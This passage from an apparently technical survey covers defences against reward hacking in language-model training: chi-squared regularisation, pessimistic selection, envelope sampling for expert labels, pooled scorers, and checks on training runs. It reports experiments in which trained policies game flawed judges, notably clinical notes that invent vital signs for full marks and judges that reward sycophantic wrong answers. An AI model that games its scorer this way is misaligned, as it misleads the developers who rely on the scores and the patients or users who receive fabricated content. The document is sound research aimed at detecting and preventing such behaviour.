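The weights grow about linearly with reward for outputs that become more likely, because the ratio soon exceeds its logarithm. They still shrink exponentially for outputs that become less likely, because the logarithm dominates there. If rewards span a range R, no output becomes more than about 1 + R/α times as likely. With KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). If R is 4 and α and β are both 0.5, these limits are about 9 and about 3,000.

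With suitable tuning, χPO guarantees that the trained policy's true reward is lower than any other policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of pairs and C is the other policy's coverage coefficient. So with enough pairs, χPO does nearly as well as, or better than, any policy that the data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover all the policies that training could produce, including the worst ones.

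The proof assumes that:

- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model;
- both responses in each pair come from the reference policy;
- the network can represent the best policy for the combined penalty;
- the rewards implied by the policy stay within a fixed range.

The bound's constant includes exp(2R), which is again about 3,000 for a range of 4, so no one could use the bound to decide how many pairs to collect. The best α also depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. A default α that shrinks with 1/√n doesn't require knowing those quantities, but the bound then grows with C instead of √C.

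### Pessimistic selection

The same penalty works without training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose among a model's outputs.

1. Draw N outputs from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ that makes the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/α) over these outputs equal to 1.
3. Draw new outputs one at a time. Accept each with probability proportional to its weight, scaled so that the highest possible score is always accepted.
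4. Return the first accepted output, or one extra draw if N attempts all fail.

In the running example with α = 0.1, the method never accepts the first response, accepts the second 3% of the time and the third 35% of the time, and always accepts the fourth. It needs about 31 draws on average, and this number grows only in proportion to 1/α. Sampling the KL target in the same way can require exponentially many draws as β falls.

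Let ε² be the mean squared error of the scores on the reference policy's outputs. The bound on best-of-n's shortfall has one part that falls roughly as C/n, because more draws find better outputs, and another that grows as √(nε²), because more draws also find worse errors. Choosing n therefore means trading one part against the other. Even with the best n, the bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems best-of-n can do no better. Pessimistic selection achieves a shortfall proportional to √C × ε, the best guarantee possible for any method. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the best-of-n bound falls by a factor of 100 and the pessimistic one by a factor of 1,000.

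Since α now controls the caution, a larger N does no harm beyond the compute it uses. In the running example, best-of-n's true reward falls towards zero as n grows, while pessimistic selection stays near 1.13. (Best-of-n does reach 1.28 at n = 23, so a developer who could find that peak would be better off with it.)

In the running example, ε² = 0.16. A policy that always gives the third response earns 2 and has C = 25, so the guarantee's bound on the shortfall is proportional to √(25 × 0.16) = 2, which is the entire reward at stake. The recommended setting, α ≈ ε/√C, does better than this bound. Ignoring constants, it gives α = 0.08 and a true reward of 1.14, almost exactly the peak.

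Huang and colleagues tested pessimistic selection on GSM8K, using an open reward model and several base models. Best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. With pessimistic selection, the scores levelled off and accuracy didn't fall. They found that performance was essentially monotonic in n for any fixed α, but choosing α well still mattered.

The table compares the defences described so far on the running example. I did not optimise any of the settings, and the defences would rank differently on other examples.

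| Defence | True reward if the 4 is wrong | True reward if the 4 is right |
|---|---|---|
| None, β = 0.5 | 0.18 | 3.63 |
| Higher temperature, β = 1 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| Cap at 2, β = 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.59 |
| Log-sigmoid, β = 0.1 | 0.46 | 3.48 |
| Quantile, β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.13 |
| Chi-squared, α = 0.1 | 1.13 | 2.37 |
| Correct score, β = 0.5 | 1.31 | 3.63 |

The last row shows the appeal of repairing the scorer itself, since a correct score gives the best result in either case.

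### Envelope sampling

Repairing a scorer takes expert labels, and a developer can usually afford only a few. Dandapanthula and colleagues study which outputs experts should label. Ordinary samples are a poor choice when errors are rare, because experts will mostly confirm scores that were already right. Envelope sampling instead targets outputs that could become common after training.

1. Train a trial policy on the current scorer.
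2. Draw outputs from the trial policy, and keep each with a probability that is higher for outputs the trial policy seldom produces.
3. Ask experts to score the outputs that remain.
4. Revise the scorer using those labels, for example by rewriting a judge's rubric.
5. Discard the trial policy and train the original model on the revised scorer.

The second step comes from a bound on the value lost, meaning the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective with the true reward. If experts label outputs from a distribution ρ, and r′ is the revised score, then

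$$\text{value lost} \le \frac{B}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(r - r')$$

B is the largest factor by which any policy between the trained and ideal ones raises an output's probability above its probability under ρ. A small remaining error on the labelled outputs is reassuring only if B is also small. Under ordinary sampling, B can be very large because training may make a rare output hundreds of times as likely.

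The developer can't compute B without knowing the true reward, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume a limit on how wrong the scorer can be. For each output, they calculate the highest probability it could reach under any reward within that limit. If the trial policy gives the output probability s, the answer is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\exp(-\sigma/\beta)}, \qquad \sigma = \min\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\ S\right)$$

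M limits the standard deviation of the error under the trial policy, and S limits how much the error can differ between two outputs. Rescaling these highest probabilities to sum to one gives the envelope, and there is a proof that no other ρ has a smaller worst-case B.

In the running example at β = 0.5, M = 2 and S = 4 are large enough to allow for the actual error. The envelope then gives each of the four responses a probability of about 25%. Eight samples drawn from the envelope for labeling have a 90% chance of including the overrated response, compared with 8% for eight ordinary samples.

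Choosing S is difficult because a large S makes step 2 reject nearly every draw. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, the method needed about 240,000 draws for each one it kept. The alternative is to train a sampler with a bonus for rare outputs, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have demonstrated this only on small problems where they could list every output. They acknowledge that developers typically can't verify the assumed limit on the error.

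### The clinical notes and the sycophantic judge

The judge in the clinical-note experiment rewarded invented vital signs. In one case, the doctor had said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal, but the trial policy's note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures. The judge gave the note 18 points out of 18.

Each revised rubric was based on eight labelled notes, which came either from the original model (ordinary rubrics) or from the envelope (envelope rubrics). Both kinds discouraged inventions, but envelope rubrics gave the lowest score to any note with an invented vital sign, while ordinary rubrics only reduced or capped the score. After 32 training updates, the two gave similar results, so a developer who stopped checking then would have missed the later problem. By 64 updates, 15.1% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs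 with the ordinary rubric, compared with 2.1% with the envelope rubric. By 128 updates, the gap had widened, and quality on the reference scale was 0.095 higher with the envelope rubric (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150).

The experiment used only three random seeds. An earlier version with different models gave the same pattern in a single run, with 17.4% of notes badly fabricated after ordinary labels and 0.2% after envelope labels.

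The results also raise the question of whether the envelope is necessary. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled the trial policy's outputs directly, skipping the selection in step 2, and got these results after 64 updates:

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, out of 192 | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.589 | 29 | 6.7 |
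| Trial policy | 0.680 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.6 |

The simpler method did at least as well. The two methods could not differ much, because the envelope sampler aimed to keep 80% of the trial policy's notes, and the methods shared 17 of 24 labelled notes across the three seeds. Most of the benefit seems to come from looking at what training produces, which developers already do when they collect new labels between rounds.

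The envelope helps more when the scorer overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. In a simulation with four bad outputs that scored 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, the trial policy concentrated on the first, so labelling its samples corrected that error but left the other three in place for the next round of training. Envelope labels corrected nearly all the harm within 64 draws. The envelope can also catch good, ordinary outputs that the scorer underrates and the trial policy no longer produces.

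In the sycophancy experiment at β = 1/4, 256 labels on ordinary samples reduced the error only from 37.7% to 33.5%. The same number of labels on samples from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%, below the original model's error. Labelling the trial policy's answers reduced it to 4.8%. It took about 450 draws from the envelope to see all 116 possible answers, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

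That ratio agrees with a theorem for the rare-bad-output model. If K different outputs are bad and together make up a share ε of ordinary samples, the envelope needs roughly K log K labels, and ordinary sampling needs 1/ε times as many. But the theorem assumes each label corrects only its own output, and a language model can write the same kind of mistake in too many ways to label one by one. In practice the method depends on a revised rubric or reward model that generalises from a few labels, as the clinical rubric did.

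### Pooling several scores

A developer with several imperfect scorers can use trusted labels in another way, to learn how far to trust each one. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, call their method a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. It extends soft best-of-n by giving a candidate y the weight

$$\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \omega_i s_i(y) - s_1(y)\right)$$

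Each s_i is a score, and its coefficient ω_i measures how much to trust it. The first score is the reference policy's log-probability of y. The formula subtracts it once because the candidates already come from that policy. If ω₁ = 1 and the only other score comes from a reward model with ω₂ = 1/β, the formula reduces to ordinary soft best-of-n.

The method sets the coefficients ω_i by drawing candidates for calibration prompts, checking them against trusted answers, and adjusting the ω_i to raise the average trusted reward of the selected candidates. A coefficient can fall to zero, so that a useless scorer is ignored, or become negative, so that a high score counts against a candidate. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune roughly corresponds to tuning only the reward model's coefficient and keeping it nonnegative.

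The first test used multiple-choice science questions with pictures. A vision-language model answered 63.4% correctly by sampling and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. The test paired this model with an artificial scorer whose accuracy could be controlled, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. When the scorer was accurate, the learned coefficients favored its scores. As it got worse, they put more weight on the model, and combined accuracy fell back to roughly the model's own level. When the scorer's accuracy dropped below about 40%, near the level of guessing, its coefficient became negative and combined accuracy rose again, because a score that is reliably wrong helps to rule out answers.

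The second test pooled the log-probabilities of four small language models on GSM8K, with 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 for testing. The table gives average accuracy in percent for 20 to 200 candidates per problem. "Best single rule" is the best-of-n version that turned out to perform best, and "pooled, top candidate" returns the candidate with the highest pooled score.

| Model that wrote the answers | One sample | Best single rule | Pooled, soft selection | Pooled, top candidate |
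|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Learning the coefficients improved the three weaker models by 1.4 to 3.4 points when the method returned the top candidate, but didn't help the strongest. The pools relied heavily on Phi-3.5-mini, which got 81.5% of problems right in a single attempt, more than any pool built on the other models' answers. For this task it would have been better to use Phi-3.5-mini's answer.

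Wang and colleagues also explain why adding scorers has limited value if they make the same mistakes. Suppose there are two answers, and each scorer's preference for the right one is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1. One scorer picks the right answer 84% of the time. Combining four independent scorers raises this to 98%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, four scorers reach only 90%, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%.

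Because each scorer has a single coefficient, calibration cannot target rare errors. If a reward model is right on 99.9% of outputs and badly wrong on the rest, calibration can only lower its coefficient for all of them, which amounts to raising β. The calibration set must also contain the errors, so it should have as many candidates per prompt as the developer plans to use later. That is practical for maths answers, which a program can check, but if people must rate the outputs, 200 prompts with 200 candidates each would require 40,000 ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models on narrow tasks.

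### Checking a training run

Whichever defence a developer uses, a few checks can show whether high scores are misleading the training. The first two need only the weights.

The first check is the effective sample size, N_eff, for each prompt. If it is near 1, a single output determines what the model learns from that prompt, so that output's score needs to be right. By the chi-squared inequality, √(MSE × N/N_eff), where MSE is the scorer's mean squared error, estimates how large the average error could be after training. A high N_eff can mean that the batch contains no bad outputs yet, or no good ones. A low N_eff is only a reason to look at the samples, because neither N_eff nor the share of weight held by the top 5% of samples predicted failure in Töpperwien and colleagues' experiments.

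The next check is the share of the total weight held by the top 1% of samples across all prompts. The calculation should first subtract each prompt's average score, so that arbitrary constants don't affect the result. It should not divide by the estimated Z, because with eight samples per prompt this would limit the top 1% to 8% of the weight whatever the scores. If scores are normal with standard deviation s, the share in a large sample should be about 9% at β = s, 37% at β = s/2 and 95% at β = s/4. A much larger share suggests a heavy tail or a small cluster of outputs with unusual scores.

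The third check is to have people read samples drawn in proportion to their weights, which works better than reading a random selection. When one output in 1,000 is bad, 100 random outputs will probably include no bad ones, but at β = 1/4 five weighted draws from a large batch are almost certain to include one. If 30 weighted draws contain no problems, the share of problems in the weighted data is probably below 10%. The clinical-note results are the closest published support, because labelling the trial policy's notes exposed what labelling ordinary notes had missed. Reviewers should also read some ordinary outputs with low scores, in case the scorer is underrating good work.

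Fourth, the developer can measure the true reward at several temperatures, by training a model at each or previewing them with soft best-of-n. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off, the developer has reached the limit of the scorer's usefulness. If the true reward drops below the original model's, the run meets the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. This check has the strongest support, since the overoptimisation measurements described earlier all compare the two rewards as training or selection gets stronger. It does need enough ratings. If ratings vary by about 1 point, 100 ratings per temperature can detect differences of roughly 0.3 points.

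A final check is to compare independent scorers on the top-weighted outputs. If two scorers agree on ordinary samples but disagree on these, at least one is wrong, and the disputed outputs are good candidates for human review. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the scorers may share a flaw. In the sycophancy experiment, the 27-billion and 9-billion-parameter judges both favoured the user's wrong answers, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. Scorers are less likely to fail on the same outputs if they have different training data, or if one is a program that checks facts and the other is a model that judges style. The support for this check is indirect. It includes the correlation argument for pooled scores and a study by Eisenstein and others that Dandapanthula and colleagues cite. The study's title states that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate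 it.
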